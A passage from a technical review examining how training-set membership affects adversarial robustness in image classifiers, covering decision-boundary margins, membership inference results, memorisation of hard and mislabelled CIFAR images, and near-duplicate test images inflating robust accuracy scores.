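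| ImageNet, InceptionV3 | 87.9% / 80.0% | 212.4 | 218.6 | 51.75% |

They conclude that the only considerable difference is between correctly classified and misclassified images. On CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, the test images were slightly further from the boundary than the training images. *XposedMIA* (2026) also describes cases where non-members have larger distances than members, and its attack uses images of known membership to decide whether a larger distance indicates a member or a non-member.

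However, guess accuracy near 50% is weak evidence that the means are equal. For the ResNet on CIFAR-10, the means differed by only 1.0, while the distances had a standard deviation of about 15. If the distances followed a bell curve, the best possible threshold would give about 51.3% correct guesses. The observed 51.05% therefore fits a 2% gap in mean distance about as well as it fits no gap.

Other privacy attacks fail for the same reason. In *Overconfidence is a Dangerous Thing* (2023), training images (members) needed larger perturbations than test images (non-members), but the two distributions overlapped heavily. A threshold that wrongly flagged 0.1% of non-members identified only 0.12% of members. *OSLO* (2024) tested a strict distance threshold that flagged 4.4% of CIFAR-10 images as members, and 39% of the flagged images were non-members. Such thresholds identify individual training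 images poorly, but the average margins of training and test images can still differ.

### Problems with the distance estimate

The distances in the table are also crude. Rezaei and Liu moved each image in fixed steps in the direction that raised the loss fastest, until the label changed. They then narrowed down the crossing point between the last two positions and measured its straight-line distance from the original image. This method finds a boundary point but doesn't search for the nearest one. They acknowledge that a more accurate method might reveal more about membership.

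Some results suggest that the distance estimate was insensitive. For the ResNet on CIFAR-10, the mean distance was 50.5 for misclassified test images and 50.3 for correctly classified ones. On MNIST, by contrast, the same method put misclassified test images about a hundred times closer to the boundary than correctly classified ones, and Mickisch and colleagues also found misclassified images much closer. The estimate also barely differed between AlexNet and DenseNet on CIFAR-10, with mean distances of 50.3 and 50.2 for correctly classified test images, although their test accuracies were 77% and 95%.

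Part of the problem could be gradients that are too small for an attack to follow. *Understanding the geometry of deep learning with decision boundary volume* (2026) reports that such gradients made a one-step attack much less useful for measuring the decision boundary in networks trained well past their best test loss.

Correctly classified members and non-members did differ in the size of their loss gradients in at least one network. Rezaei and Liu could guess membership correctly about 70% of the time from gradient size for the DenseNet on CIFAR-100, compared with 49.74% from distance to the decision boundary. This doesn't prove that their margins differ, because the loss gradient also shrinks when confidence rises without the boundary moving.

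*Leveraging Adversarial Examples to Quantify Membership Information Leakage* (Del Grosso, Jalalzai and colleagues, 2022) attacked the same trained CIFAR-100 networks with a stronger method and got different results. It measured how large a perturbation the attack used to make the network confidently wrong. For the DenseNet, a random training image needed a larger perturbation than a random image from outside the training set in 68% of pairs (chance would be 50%). But most images that the network misclassified before the attack scored zero, so part of this difference comes from the network's higher accuracy on its training images.

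The size of this effect can be estimated by assuming that every misclassified image scored zero. The DenseNet misclassified about 17% of test images and almost no training images, so the member automatically scored higher in 17% of pairs. The remaining 51 percentage points must come from the other 83% of pairs, in which the network classified both images correctly, so the member scored higher in about 61% of those. The same calculation gives about 64% for the ResNet and 56% for AlexNet.

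These estimates suggest that training examples differ from test examples even when the network classifies both correctly. They don't show whether the difference is a larger margin, since Del Grosso and colleagues say they were not estimating the distance to the decision boundary.

### What restricting the comparison to correct answers can hide

Looking only at correctly classified images removes the first term of the formula above, but it also leaves more hard images among the members than among the non-members. This happens because the network usually classifies hard images correctly if it trained on them, but often misclassifies hard images it never saw.

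In this invented example, the same 100 images serve once as members and once as non-members:

| | Number of images | Margin as non-members | Margin as members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy images | 80 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| Hard images | 20 | misclassified | 0.6 |
| Mean over correct answers | | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Training on the images raised the margin of every easy one and led the network to classify every hard one correctly, but the comparison shows no gap. If the hard images had a margin of 0.3 as members, the members' mean would be 0.94, and training would seem to have made images easier to attack. Restricting the comparison to the 80 images that the network classifies correctly in both cases gives the true gap of 0.1.

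The effect of this restriction depends on the difference in clean accuracy between training and test images. It hardly affects the MNIST result, because the LeNet classified over 99% of both groups correctly. For AlexNet on CIFAR-100, the restriction keeps 92% of the training images but only 44% of the test images. Even for the ResNet on CIFAR-10, about 5.6% of the correctly classified training images have no counterpart among the correctly classified test images. If these had half the usual margin, they would lower the training mean by nearly 3%, more than the 2% gap that Rezaei and Liu measured.

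Membership may also matter most for the hard images. *Boundary-targeted Membership Inference Attacks on Safety Classifiers* (2026) tested text classifiers and found that membership was disproportionately easy to infer for the examples with the lowest confidence in the correct label. An average over mostly easy examples could hide such an effect.

### Comparing an image with its neighbours

One way to reduce the influence of difficulty is to compare each image with slightly altered copies of itself. Xu and Tan (2023), in *Membership inference attack with relative decision boundary distance*, shifted each image by one pixel up, down, left and right. They then subtracted the average margin of these neighbours from the margin of the original:

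$$r(x) = m(x) - \frac{1}{4}\sum_{j=1}^{4} m(x_j).$$

Suppose an easy non-member has a margin of 1.5 and its neighbours also average 1.5, while a hard member has a margin of 0.6 and its neighbours average 0.4. The non-member has the larger plain margin, but subtracting the neighbours' average gives a relative margin of 0 for the non-member and 0.2 for the member. *On the Importance of Difficulty Calibration in Membership Inference Attacks* (2021) had already applied a similar correction to the loss, and the corrected loss separated members from non-members much better than the raw loss did.

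Xu and Tan first tested the plain margin, using HopSkipJump, on networks that overfitted to different degrees. Each score below is the chance that a randomly chosen member has a larger margin than a randomly chosen non-member, so 0.5 means the margin does not separate the two groups.

| Images | Training set | Clean accuracy gap | Score, all images | Score, correct answers only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
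| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 18 points | 0.698 | 0.629 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10,000 | 24 points | 0.753 | 0.671 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5,000 | 28 points | 0.822 | 0.727 |
| CIFAR-100 | 50,000 | 34 points | 0.784 | 0.672 |
| CIFAR-100 | 40,000 | 39 points | 0.809 | 0.693 |
| CIFAR-100 | 30,000 | 42 points | 0.832 | 0.719 |

Including misclassified images inflates every score, as expected from Rezaei and Liu's argument, but a difference between training and test images remains among those classified correctly. Each test set had 1,000 images, so chance alone would rarely move a score more than 0.04 from 0.5.

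HopSkipJump can overestimate the distance when a poor random starting image leads it to a distant part of the boundary. In a test on 200 images, its estimate was more than 10% above the shortest known distance for 93 of them. Xu and Tan reduced the number of such errors to one by starting from an image of every class and dropping the least promising ones during the search. This raised the score for correct answers slightly, to 0.638 on CIFAR-10 and 0.681 on CIFAR-100. Subtracting the neighbours' margins then raised it to 0.715 and 0.723.

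An image and its shifted copies are about equally difficult, so difficulty can't easily explain this improvement. It suggests that the boundary lies slightly further from the exact training image than from its shifted copies. But the copies only approximate what the image's margin would be if the network hadn't trained on it. If training on an image also increases the margins of its shifted copies, the subtraction removes part of the effect. Another weakness is that easy members and hard non-members can both get low values, as *Learning-Based Difficulty Calibration for Enhanced Membership Inference Attacks* (2024) points out for scores of this kind. Even with the relative margin, a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of non-members found only 4.0% of members on CIFAR-10 and 2.4% on CIFAR-100.

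### Overfitting and the training method

Xu and Tan's networks overfitted much more than most of the networks that showed no robustness gap. The least overfitted of Xu and Tan's networks had a clean accuracy gap of 18 points, compared with less than one point for the LeNet on MNIST. Within each collection, the score for correct answers rose as the training set shrank and the accuracy gap widened. Li and Zhang found a very large gap in a network trained on only 100 images, which fits the same trend.

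The accuracy gap can't be the only influence on the score, because the CIFAR-100 network had a larger gap than the CIFAR-10 network (34 points against 28) but a lower score (0.672 against 0.727). This may be partly because the comparison includes only correctly classified examples, which excludes more of the hard non-members on CIFAR-100.

The training method can matter even when every image is in the training set. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues took a standard CIFAR-10 network and replaced 100 of its training images with adversarial versions that kept the correct labels. After brief further training, the decision boundary had moved much further away from those 100 images in the direction of the original attack. It moved much less around 1,000 training images left unchanged. Test accuracy was 90% before and after. Both groups were in the training set, so the difference came from training on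 the adversarial versions. Adversarial training does this to the whole training set, so the gap of nearly 50 points that Song and colleagues found is compatible with similar margins under standard training.

For a network with standard training and similar clean accuracy on training and test images, the evidence suggests that average margins on the two sets differ by at most a few percent. Overfitted networks have larger margins on training images, even among correctly classified images, but assigning misclassified images a margin of zero makes the difference look much larger than it is.

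## The view that the difference lies in memorised hard examples

The third view is that membership in the training set matters modestly for most images but greatly for a minority of hard ones, because a network can get those right only by memorising them. If training on an image made no difference to its robustness for 95 images out of 100 and decided it for the other five, the average membership gap would be only five percentage points.

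The main evidence is an experiment that Lee and colleagues first published in 2025. They ranked the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images by difficulty, measured as how often a network misclassified each image during training. They then adversarially trained one network on all 50,000 images, with a perturbation limit of 8/255, and another on all but the hardest 5,000. On those 5,000 images, the first network reached up to 100% robust accuracy and the second got 0%.

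They repeated the comparison with the 5,000 easiest images. A network that had never trained on these images still classified a significant share of them correctly under attack, so removing a tenth of the training data doesn't ruin a network's robustness on the removed images. Because both networks were tested on the same images, differences in difficulty can't explain the 100-point gap.

### Why attacks make hard images harder

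In a linear classifier, the push that an example gives to the weights during training is proportional to one minus the model's confidence in the correct label. If the weights have length 1 and an attacker moves an easy example from distance 5 to distance 4 from the decision boundary, its push grows from 0.007 to 0.018. If the attacker moves a hard example the same 1 unit towards the boundary from distance 0.5, its push grows from 0.38 to 0.62, an increase more than twenty times as large. Lee and colleagues prove a general version of this result for perturbations smaller than the average of the two distances.

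The same pattern appeared in deep networks. As the perturbation limit rose from zero to 8/255, the average error on the 10,000 hardest training images grew considerably, while the average error on the 10,000 easiest hardly changed.

Adversarially trained networks also fitted the hard images late. After 100 of 200 passes through the data, the procedure reduces the size of each training step. From that point, robust accuracy rose on the hardest training images and fell rapidly on test images, while accuracy on the easiest training images did not change. Lee and colleagues conclude that memorising hard images causes most of the decline known as robust overfitting. The timing is consistent with this, but smaller steps also change other things.

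### A feature that is robust only in training

Lee and colleagues explain the 100% and the 0% using a model with two classes, in which each image consists of a few measurable features. Each feature has an average value in the direction of the correct class, plus random variation with a standard deviation of 1. The attacker can shift any feature by up to $\epsilon$. A feature with average $\eta$, larger than $\epsilon$, usually still points to the correct class after the attack. A feature with average $\beta\eta$, smaller than $\epsilon$, usually doesn't.

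| Feature | Normal images | Hard images in the training set | Hard images outside it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust feature | $\eta$ | 0 | 0 |
| Many weak features | $\beta\eta$ | $\beta\eta$ | $\beta\eta$ |
| Memorisation feature | 0 | $\eta$ | $\beta\eta$ |

The memorisation feature stands for whatever lets a network recognise one particular hard image. It is as strong as a robust feature on images the network was trained on, but as fragile as a weak feature on other images.

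Adversarial training gives the weak features no weight, because the attacker can overturn them. The prediction for a hard image then depends only on the memorisation feature. With $\eta = 3$, $\beta = 0.2$ and $\epsilon = 1.5$, and no constant term in the classifier, the model gets 99.9% of hard members right without an attack and 93% under attack. For hard non-members, the figures are 73% and 18%.

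Lee and colleagues argue that robust and weak features alone can't explain their results. If the hard images had robust features, a network trained on the other 45,000 images should have learned those features and got some of the hard images right. If the hard images had only weak features, no network could have reached 100% accuracy on them under attack, even in training.

However, the argument doesn't rule out that a hard image might have a robust feature that appears in no other training image, such as the markings of a rare breed of dog. A network trained without the image would then fail on it, and a network trained with it would succeed, just as in the experiment. Testing a new photograph of the same breed could distinguish the two explanations, because a robust feature should carry over to the new photograph and survive an attack there, but a memorisation feature shouldn't.

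A second experiment bears on this indirectly. Lee and colleagues trained networks on the 10,000 hardest images alone or on the 10,000 easiest alone, and measured their accuracy on test images:

| Training method and measure | Hardest 10,000 | Easiest 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training, clean accuracy | 77.6% | 78.5% |
| Adversarial training at 2/255, robust accuracy | 22.5% | 62.0% |
| Adversarial training at 4/255, robust accuracy | 9.0% | 51.5% |
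| Adversarial training at 8/255, robust accuracy | 8.7% | 39.6% |

For ordinary classification, the hard images were as useful as the easy ones. But at perturbation sizes of 4/255 and above, a network trained only on hard images did worse on new images under attack than random guessing, which would be right 10% of the time.

### New images that resemble the memorised ones

Xu and colleagues tested more directly whether robustness carries over from an unusual training image to similar new images. They worked with CIFAR-100 and classed a training image as atypical if its memorisation score was above 0.15, which was true of about 40% of the training set. To find related test images, they used an influence score, which is the memorisation score with a test image $j$ in place of the training image $i$ as the one to be labelled:

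$$\text{infl}(i,j) = P\big(h_S(x'_j)=y'_j\big) - P\big(h_{S\setminus i}(x'_j)=y'_j\big).$$ Test images with an influence above 0.15 from some atypical training image formed the matching test group. The pairs usually look alike.

With adversarial training, robust accuracy on the atypical training images reached about 80% in a smaller network and nearly 100% in a larger one. On the related test images, robust accuracy stayed near 10% throughout training, while clean accuracy rose to almost 40%. So the networks learned something from the atypical images that applied to similar new ones, but most of it failed under attack. This would be expected if the networks relied on a memorisation feature, and it counts against the idea that they learn a separate robust feature from each hard image.

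Xu and colleagues explain the result by arguing that robustness requires extra data and that an unusual kind of image may have only one or two examples in the training set. On this explanation, a rare breed of dog is fragile only because the training set has so few photographs of it, and a few hundred would make it an easy case.

### How memorised images affect the rest

Memorising a hard image may also widen the membership gap by making a network less robust on images it never trained on.

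Xu and colleagues trained networks on all the typical CIFAR-100 images, meaning those with memorisation scores below 0.02, together with none, a fifth or all of the atypical ones. They then tested the networks on typical images. In the smaller network, adding all the atypical images lowered clean accuracy from 92% to 85% and robust accuracy from 52% to 44%. More training data would normally help, so the harm from these images must have outweighed that benefit. Under standard training, however, adding them slightly raised clean accuracy on typical test images.

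The choice of test images somewhat favours this result. Xu and colleagues excluded from the typical group any test image that depended noticeably on an atypical training image, which left out most images that could have benefited. This could hide a benefit to the excluded images, but it can't produce an eight-point loss.

The cost also shows up within a single training run. In another experiment, they compared the same kind of network at two moments, when its overall robust accuracy was highest and when its overall clean accuracy was highest:

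| CIFAR-100 test images | Best robust accuracy | Best clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Typical, clean | 90.6% | 88.3% |
| Typical, under attack | 59.0% | 51.0% |
| Atypical, clean | 29.5% | 40.1% |
| Atypical, under attack | 7.7% | 8.3% |

Between these two moments, the network's clean accuracy on atypical images rose by more than ten points, but its robust accuracy on them barely rose, and its robust accuracy on typical images fell by eight points.

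Xu and colleagues suspect that the most harmful images are those that resemble another class, such as a plate that looks much like an apple. A network that learns to call everything with those features a plate will have trouble with apples. To support this, they report that the network's internal representations of different classes moved closer together as they added atypical images. That result is hard to interpret, because the formula they give for the distance between classes measures similarity, so the reported change would mean that the classes moved apart.

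### Training without the hard images

If memorised hard images make a network less robust on new ones, taking them out of the training set should help. Lee and colleagues did this with CIFAR-10:

| Training images removed | Clean test accuracy | Robust test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.19% | 51.80% |
| Easiest 10,000 | 87.27% | 49.71% |
| Hardest 10,000 | 84.70% | 53.36% |

Removing the hardest fifth of the training data improved robust accuracy by 1.6 points, but removing more made it fall again. The gain was smaller when the perturbation limit was smaller.

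Lee and colleagues' model of the memorisation feature predicts the direction of this effect, but only indirectly. Normal images have no memorisation feature, so giving that feature more weight affects them only by reducing the relative weight of the robust feature. The classifier's constant term, a fixed preference for one class, then decides more cases. If the constant is zero, the predicted harm disappears. An attacker adding the memorisation feature to a normal image would be a more natural explanation, but their formulas for normal images leave this out.

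Much of the gain from pruning could simply come from a change in class proportions. Hard images are very unevenly spread over the ten classes, so removing them changes how often the network sees each class. In a further test with TRADES, a variant of adversarial training, Lee and colleagues used four measures of difficulty to remove either the hardest tenth of all images or the hardest tenth of each class. Robust accuracy was 54.08% without pruning. It rose to between 54.25% and 54.64% when they ignored class, but stayed between 53.97% and 54.22% when they removed a tenth of each class.

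Two other results are harder to explain that way. In one, Lee and colleagues kept the 5,000 hardest images but gave them random labels. Clean accuracy fell from 86.8% to 82.3%, while robust accuracy fell only from 46.1% to 45.7%. Giving the hardest images correct rather than random labels therefore did little for robustness on new images.

In the other, they kept every image but softened the labels, so the network was no longer trained towards complete certainty. Softening all labels equally left robust accuracy almost unchanged, at 51.99% compared with 51.80%. Softening them in proportion to difficulty, with about the same average strength, raised it to 54.03% while barely reducing clean accuracy. Robust accuracy rose from 67.6% to 68.7% in the five easier classes and from 36.0% to 39.4% in the five harder ones. This suggests that the damage comes less from including hard images than from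 training the network to be certain about them.

### Mislabelled images and the points around them

Mislabelled images are an extreme case of memorisation, because nothing in the rest of the data supports their labels. Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues (2020), in *How benign is benign overfitting?*, explain how such images can make a network vulnerable. Suppose a training photograph of a dog is labelled "cat" and the network has fitted that label. Any new dog picture close enough to the photograph is open to attack, because an attacker can alter it to match the photograph, which the network classifies as "cat". The network may still classify the unaltered picture correctly, so clean accuracy doesn't reveal the problem.

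They turn this into a theorem. In a simple case, the data fall into $K$ equally common clusters, each belonging to one class and each fitting inside a ball of radius $\rho$. A fraction $\eta$ of the training labels is wrong. If the number of training examples $m$ satisfies

$$m \ge \frac{K}{\eta}\,\ln\frac{K}{\delta},$$

then with probability at least $1-\delta$ every cluster contains a wrong label. Any classifier that fits the training data perfectly is then vulnerable everywhere to perturbations of size $2\rho$. With 100 clusters, 1% wrong labels and $\delta = 0.05$, about 76,000 examples are enough, which is an average of about eight wrong labels per cluster.

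Sanyal and colleagues tested the idea on an artificial task with noisy copies of just two images, a handwritten 0 and a handwritten 1. With some wrong labels in the training set, networks could reach a test error near zero and still be highly vulnerable to attack. Most of the successful adversarial examples lay close to mislabelled training images of the opposite class in the network's internal representation. Far fewer adversarial examples succeeded early in training, before the network had fitted the wrong labels. Robust accuracy also fell much faster than clean accuracy on the full MNIST dataset as the share of random labels grew.

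Real images may not form such tight clusters, so Paleka and Sanyal (2022), in *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise*, prove a version without that assumption. For any data confined to a bounded region, it guarantees that at least a quarter of new examples are vulnerable once the training set is large enough. For MNIST, that would take around $10^{784}$ images, whereas the effect already appears with 50,000. Paleka and Sanyal also show that no general theorem can do much better, because for some kinds of data a classifier can fit every wrong label and remain robust almost everywhere else.

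The damage in practice must therefore depend on how neural networks in particular fit a wrong label. A network could confine the error to a tiny region around the mislabelled image, but the experiments suggest it usually doesn't. Paleka and Sanyal also found that mistakes by human labellers do less harm than the same number of random errors, so experiments with random labels may exaggerate the effect of the mistakes in ordinary datasets.

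### Whether adversarial training memorises more or less

Sanyal and colleagues conclude that adversarial training avoids memorising some mislabelled and rare images, which seems to conflict with the finding that some networks reach 100% robust accuracy on the hardest images. In one experiment, 9,000 of the 60,000 MNIST training images (15%) had random labels. A standard network fitted all of these labels, while an adversarially trained one misclassified 997 training images, 994 of which had random labels. The adversarially trained network therefore still fitted nearly nine in ten of the random labels.

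The share of training examples a network fails to fit also depends on the training setup. When Sanyal and colleagues trained against stronger attacks on CIFAR-10, clean accuracy on the training images fell to 86%, whereas Xu and colleagues' CIFAR-100 networks fitted at least 99% of their training images.

*Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2021) tested the extreme case by giving every CIFAR-10 training image a random label. Ordinary adversarial training failed to fit the data at all, but TRADES reached nearly 100% accuracy on the training images, both clean and under attack. Random labels contain nothing to learn about new images, so all of this robustness came from memorisation. A network can evidently learn arbitrary labels for nearly all of 50,000 images and keep its predictions stable around them, so high robust accuracy on training images is not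 evidence that it has learned robust features.

The two methods differ in how they start. Ordinary adversarial training demands the right answer on attacked images from the outset, and with random labels this makes the updates too erratic to get anywhere. TRADES uses the loss

$$L\big(f(x),y\big) + \beta \max_{x'} D\big(f(x)\,\|\,f(x')\big),$$

where $D$ measures how far the network's output changes between the original image $x$ and its attacked version $x'$, and $\beta$ sets the weight of this second term. The network first memorises the unperturbed images and then extends each answer to the surrounding region. When Dong and colleagues began ordinary adversarial training with unperturbed images and phased in the attacks, it could fit random labels too.

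They also tested whether the same images are hard for different networks, by training two networks separately and ranking all the training images by their loss under attack. The rank correlation was 0.85, which means that for about 92% of image pairs, the same image had the higher loss in both networks. The result was similar for two different network designs. Difficulty under attack therefore depends largely on the image, and a ranking from one network should be a good guide to which images are hard for another.

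In *On the Privacy Effect of Data Enhancement via the Lens of Memorization*, Li, Li and colleagues (2022) found that memorisation scores on CIFAR-100 were generally higher under adversarial training than under standard training, based on a random sample of 5,000 images. They trained 128 networks with each method, and each image was in the training set for half of them.

Their accuracy figures show where the increase comes from. In this design, the average memorisation score must be about equal to the clean accuracy on members minus the clean accuracy on non-members:

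| Images and training method | Clean accuracy, members | Clean accuracy, non-members | Average score implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, standard | 100.0% | 92.8% | 0.07 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial | 99.2% | 82.2% | 0.17 |
| CIFAR-100, standard | 100.0% | 70.3% | 0.30 |
| CIFAR-100, adversarial | 99.5% | 51.3% | 0.48 |

Adversarially trained networks have higher memorisation scores than standard ones because they do much worse on images they haven't trained on, not because they fit their training images better. This removes most of the conflict with Sanyal and colleagues, because an adversarially trained network can fail to fit a few of the oddest images and still depend on memorisation for many more images than a standard network does.

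### Images that a network cannot learn robustly

*Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, by Lee and Chung (2026), offers a theory of how a few hard images can damage a network's robustness on easy ones. (This is Hongsin Lee, not the Hyungyu Lee who led the experiment with the 5,000 hardest images.) The theory is about adversarial distillation, in which a student network trains on attacked images but learns from the probabilities given by a robust teacher network instead of from plain labels.

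They began by looking for images that no training method could get a network to learn robustly. For each of four network designs, they trained 60 networks using six methods and stopped each at its best robust accuracy. With ResNet-18, a mid-sized design, all 60 networks misclassified the same 5,217 training images. The number was 8,979 for a small design and 1,559 for the largest. Larger networks could learn many of the images that smaller ones couldn't, so bad labels can't be the whole explanation. The result also qualifies the agreement that Dong and colleagues found, since networks may rank images similarly but differ in how many they can learn.

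The theory assumes a student that can use one robust feature but not another. Learnable images contain the first feature, unlearnable images contain the second, and every image also contains random noise unique to it. If the teacher gives the correct class a probability $p$ and the student gives it $q$, the image's contribution to the student's training update is proportional to $p-q$. On an unlearnable image, the student initially has no feature it can use, so $q$ is about 0.5. If the teacher is also unsure, with $p = 0.5$, the image contributes nothing to the update. If the teacher is confident, with $p$ close to 1, the image keeps contributing, and the student can match the teacher only by memorising the image's noise.

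Lee and Chung prove that when the teacher's predictions are confident, the noise the student memorises eventually outweighs the robust feature it had learned, and the student loses its robustness on new learnable images. Uncertain predictions from the teacher prevent this. A few unlearnable images can be enough, since the theorem applies when their number is at most about the logarithm of the number of input dimensions. An ordinary label works like a fully confident prediction from a teacher, so the same mechanism could operate in plain adversarial training. It would also explain why softening the labels of hard images helped in Lee and colleagues' experiment.

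In effect, the theorem describes how a memorisation feature could arise, whereas Lee and colleagues assume one. But it makes the strong assumption that attacks during training change only the part of the image that contains the robust feature, never the noise. The student can therefore rely on memorised noise without penalty until someone attacks it at test time. In real adversarial training, the attacker can change every pixel.

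### The missing random subset

Lee and colleagues chose the hardest images by counting mistakes during training. A network makes most of its mistakes on an image before it has fitted it, when it is much like a network that never trained on that image. The ranking therefore selects images that networks get wrong when they haven't trained on them, so a result near 0% was almost certain in advance. The 100% result was less predictable, since the network could have failed to fit such images. The easiest images have the opposite bias, because networks get them right early, with help from similar images.

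Removing all 5,000 hard images at once can also remove most of the images similar to any one of them. If many are odd pictures of cats, the second network trains without a given odd cat and without most of the others that might have helped it classify that cat. Some of the 100-point gap could then come from losing a whole kind of image.

The missing control is a random subset. Removing 5,000 images at random would take away only a tenth of each kind, and comparing networks trained with and without those images on the images themselves would give the average membership gap. Results on the easy images already show that a network can be robust on images it never trained on, and that removing 5,000 images doesn't generally cause the collapse seen on the hard ones. But the easy and hard images are the two ends of the range, which leaves out the 40,000 in between.

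Ordinary test images roughly indicate what a random subset would show, because they are non-members from much the same population as the training images. In the network that Song and colleagues trained with the same perturbation limit, robust accuracy was about 49 points higher on training images than on test images. Even if the gap were 100 points on the hardest tenth of the images, that tenth would contribute only 10 of those points, and the average gap on the rest would still have to be about 44 points.

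The CIFAR-100 results support the same conclusion. Xu and colleagues' smaller network had a robust accuracy of about 85% on all its training images and 80% on the atypical 40%, which implies about 88% on the other 60%. Its robust accuracy on typical test images was 44%. The gap between training and test accuracy is therefore about 44 points for ordinary images, compared with about 70 for atypical ones. The true gap for ordinary images may be larger, because the typical test group excludes images that standard networks often misclassify.

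Under adversarial training, membership matters most for the hardest images, but its effect on the rest is more than modest. The view fits standard training better. In Li and colleagues' standard CIFAR-10 networks, clean accuracy was only 7 points higher for members than for non-members, the gap we would see if 7 images in 100 depended entirely on membership and the others not at all. Under adversarial training, the gap was 17 points before any attack, and in Song and colleagues' network it was about 49 points under attack.

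## Test examples with near-copies in the training data

A test image is a non-member if that exact image isn't in the training set. But the training set may contain another version of it, such as the same photograph cropped or recoloured, and a network that has memorised one version may recognise the other. Such test images could raise a published robustness score even though the network is no more robust on new images.

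### How common near-copies are

Both CIFAR collections, which most of the experiments on membership and robustness use, contain test images with near-copies in the training set. In *Do we train on test data?*, Barz and Denzler (2019) searched for these images. Comparing pixels would have missed copies that had been shifted, stretched or recoloured, so they trained a small network on the training images and compared its internal features, which change little under such edits. They paired each test image with its closest training image. One person then inspected the pairs, starting with the closest, and stopped after judging 20 in a row to be different.

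Two images counted as duplicates if they were almost identical in every pixel, came from the same camera shot with different processing, or showed different content that a viewer could tell apart only at a second glance.

| | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Test images with a duplicate in the training set | 286 (2.86%) | 891 (8.91%) |
| Duplicates within the test set | 39 | 104 |
| Total as a share of the test set | 3.25% | 10% |

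Barz and Denzler's headline figures of 3.3% and 10% are the totals in the last row, but only the first row matters for membership. Most of the duplicates were differently processed versions of the same shot, and CIFAR-10 had no exact duplicates. The duplicates were also spread unevenly across classes. In CIFAR-100, 33 of the 100 cockroach test images had a duplicate, while the bowl, bus and forest classes had none. Barz and Denzler suspect that narrow classes are the cause, since it is easier to find 5,000 different pictures of birds than 500 different pictures of maple trees.

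Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2018), in *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?*, had earlier counted about 800 near-duplicates in the CIFAR-10 test set (8%). They were building a new test set and wanted to exclude anything resembling an existing image, so they used a stricter rule than the makers of CIFAR-10 had. The 800 are the original test images that this rule would have excluded. Such a rule naturally flags more pairs than Barz and Denzler's search for copies of the same shot, so the two counts don't contradict each other. Their search could also have missed some copies, because it considered only one training image per test image and stopped early.

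### Clean accuracy without the near-copies

Networks rarely misclassify test images that have a copy in the training set. A ResNet-110 misclassified none of them on CIFAR-10 and 2.9% on CIFAR-100, compared with 5.3% and 26.1% of all test images. Recht and colleagues likewise found that most classifiers got 99% to 100% right on a set of 800 such images.

Barz and Denzler then replaced the duplicates with new images from Tiny Images, the collection of about 80 million web images from which both CIFAR datasets come. They called the cleaned test sets ciFAIR. Across six networks, the error rate rose by an average of 0.41 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 2.73 points on CIFAR-100. In their summary, they describe a drop in accuracy of 9% to 14%, but these figures are the relative increase in the error rate. For example, an error rate that rises from 3.89% to 4.25% has increased by about 9%.

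The copies account for only part of even these small changes. The ResNet-110's error rate rose from 5.26% on the original CIFAR-10 test set to 5.77% on the cleaned one. It had made no errors on the images with copies in the training set, so deleting those images would have raised the rate to only about 5.4%. The rest of the increase came from the replacement images, of which it misclassified about one in six. These were evidently harder than the average test image, even though Barz and Denzler checked each one by hand to avoid such a shift. On CIFAR-100, the same network's error rate rose by 3.2 points, and deleting the images with copies would account for about 2.3 of them.

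The ranking of the six networks stayed the same on CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-10, two networks that had been only 0.01 points apart changed places.

These results all measure clean accuracy. Nobody appears to have published robust accuracy on the ciFAIR test sets, although anyone with a robust network could measure it by running the usual attack on them. For now, the effect of near-copies on robustness scores has to be estimated from other measurements.

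### How much near-copies could inflate robust accuracy

Suppose a share $p$ of the test images have a copy in the training set. Let $R_{\text{in}}$ be a network's robust accuracy on those images and $R_{\text{out}}$ its robust accuracy on the others. The measured robust accuracy is then

$$R = (1-p)\,R_{\text{out}} + p\,R_{\text{in}}.$$

Recht and colleagues' follow-up study, *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), uses the same mixture for clean accuracy. Solving for $R_{\text{out}}$ gives the inflation, which is the amount by which the score exceeds robust accuracy on images without copies:

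$$R - R_{\text{out}} = \frac{p}{1-p}\,(R_{\text{in}} - R).$$

$R_{\text{in}}$ is unknown, but robust accuracy on the training images can serve as a generous estimate. In the CIFAR-10 network that Song and colleagues trained, robust accuracy was 96% on training images and 47% on test images. In Xu and colleagues' smaller CIFAR-100 network, it was about 85% on training images and 22% on test images.

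| Test set and count of copies | $p$ | $R$ | $R_{\text{in}}$ | $R_{\text{out}}$ | Inflation in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, copies in the training set only | 2.86% | 47% | 96% | 45.6% | 1.4 |
| CIFAR-10, Barz and Denzler's total | 3.3% | 47% | 96% | 45.3% | 1.7 |
| CIFAR-10, Recht and colleagues' count | 8% | 47% | 96% | 42.7% | 4.3 |
| CIFAR-100, copies in the training set only | 8.91% | 22% | 85% | 15.8% | 6.2 |
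| CIFAR-100, Barz and Denzler's total | 10% | 22% | 85% | 15.0% | 7.0 |

Given Barz and Denzler's totals, near-copies inflate robust accuracy by at most about 1.7 points on CIFAR-10 and 7 points on CIFAR-100. The gaps between training and test images in these networks are 49 and 63 points, so near-copies make the gaps look only slightly smaller than they are. On CIFAR-100, however, 7 points would be almost a third of the network's test score.

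These ceilings assume that a network is as robust on a copy as on the training image, which is unlikely. In Xu and colleagues' experiment with atypical images, very little robustness carried over from the training images to similar test images. Those pairs were looser matches than Barz and Denzler's, since clean accuracy on the test images was only about 40%, whereas the ResNet-110 classified 97% of the copied CIFAR-100 images correctly. Robustness probably carries over more to closer copies, but not completely.

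The ceilings also assume that the copied images would be no easier than the rest if their copies were not in the training set. Suppose a CIFAR-10 network has a robust accuracy of 80% on the copied images and would have had 55% on them without the copies. The copies then add 25 points on 3.3% of the test set, or 0.8 points to the overall score.

An inflation of one or two points can still change a ranking if some networks benefit more than others. Take network A, with a robust accuracy of 45.3% on new images and 96% on copied ones, and network B, with 46% and 60%. With $p$ = 3.3%, A scores 47.0% and B scores 46.5%, although B is better on new images. In general, A can overtake B if B's lead on new images is smaller than

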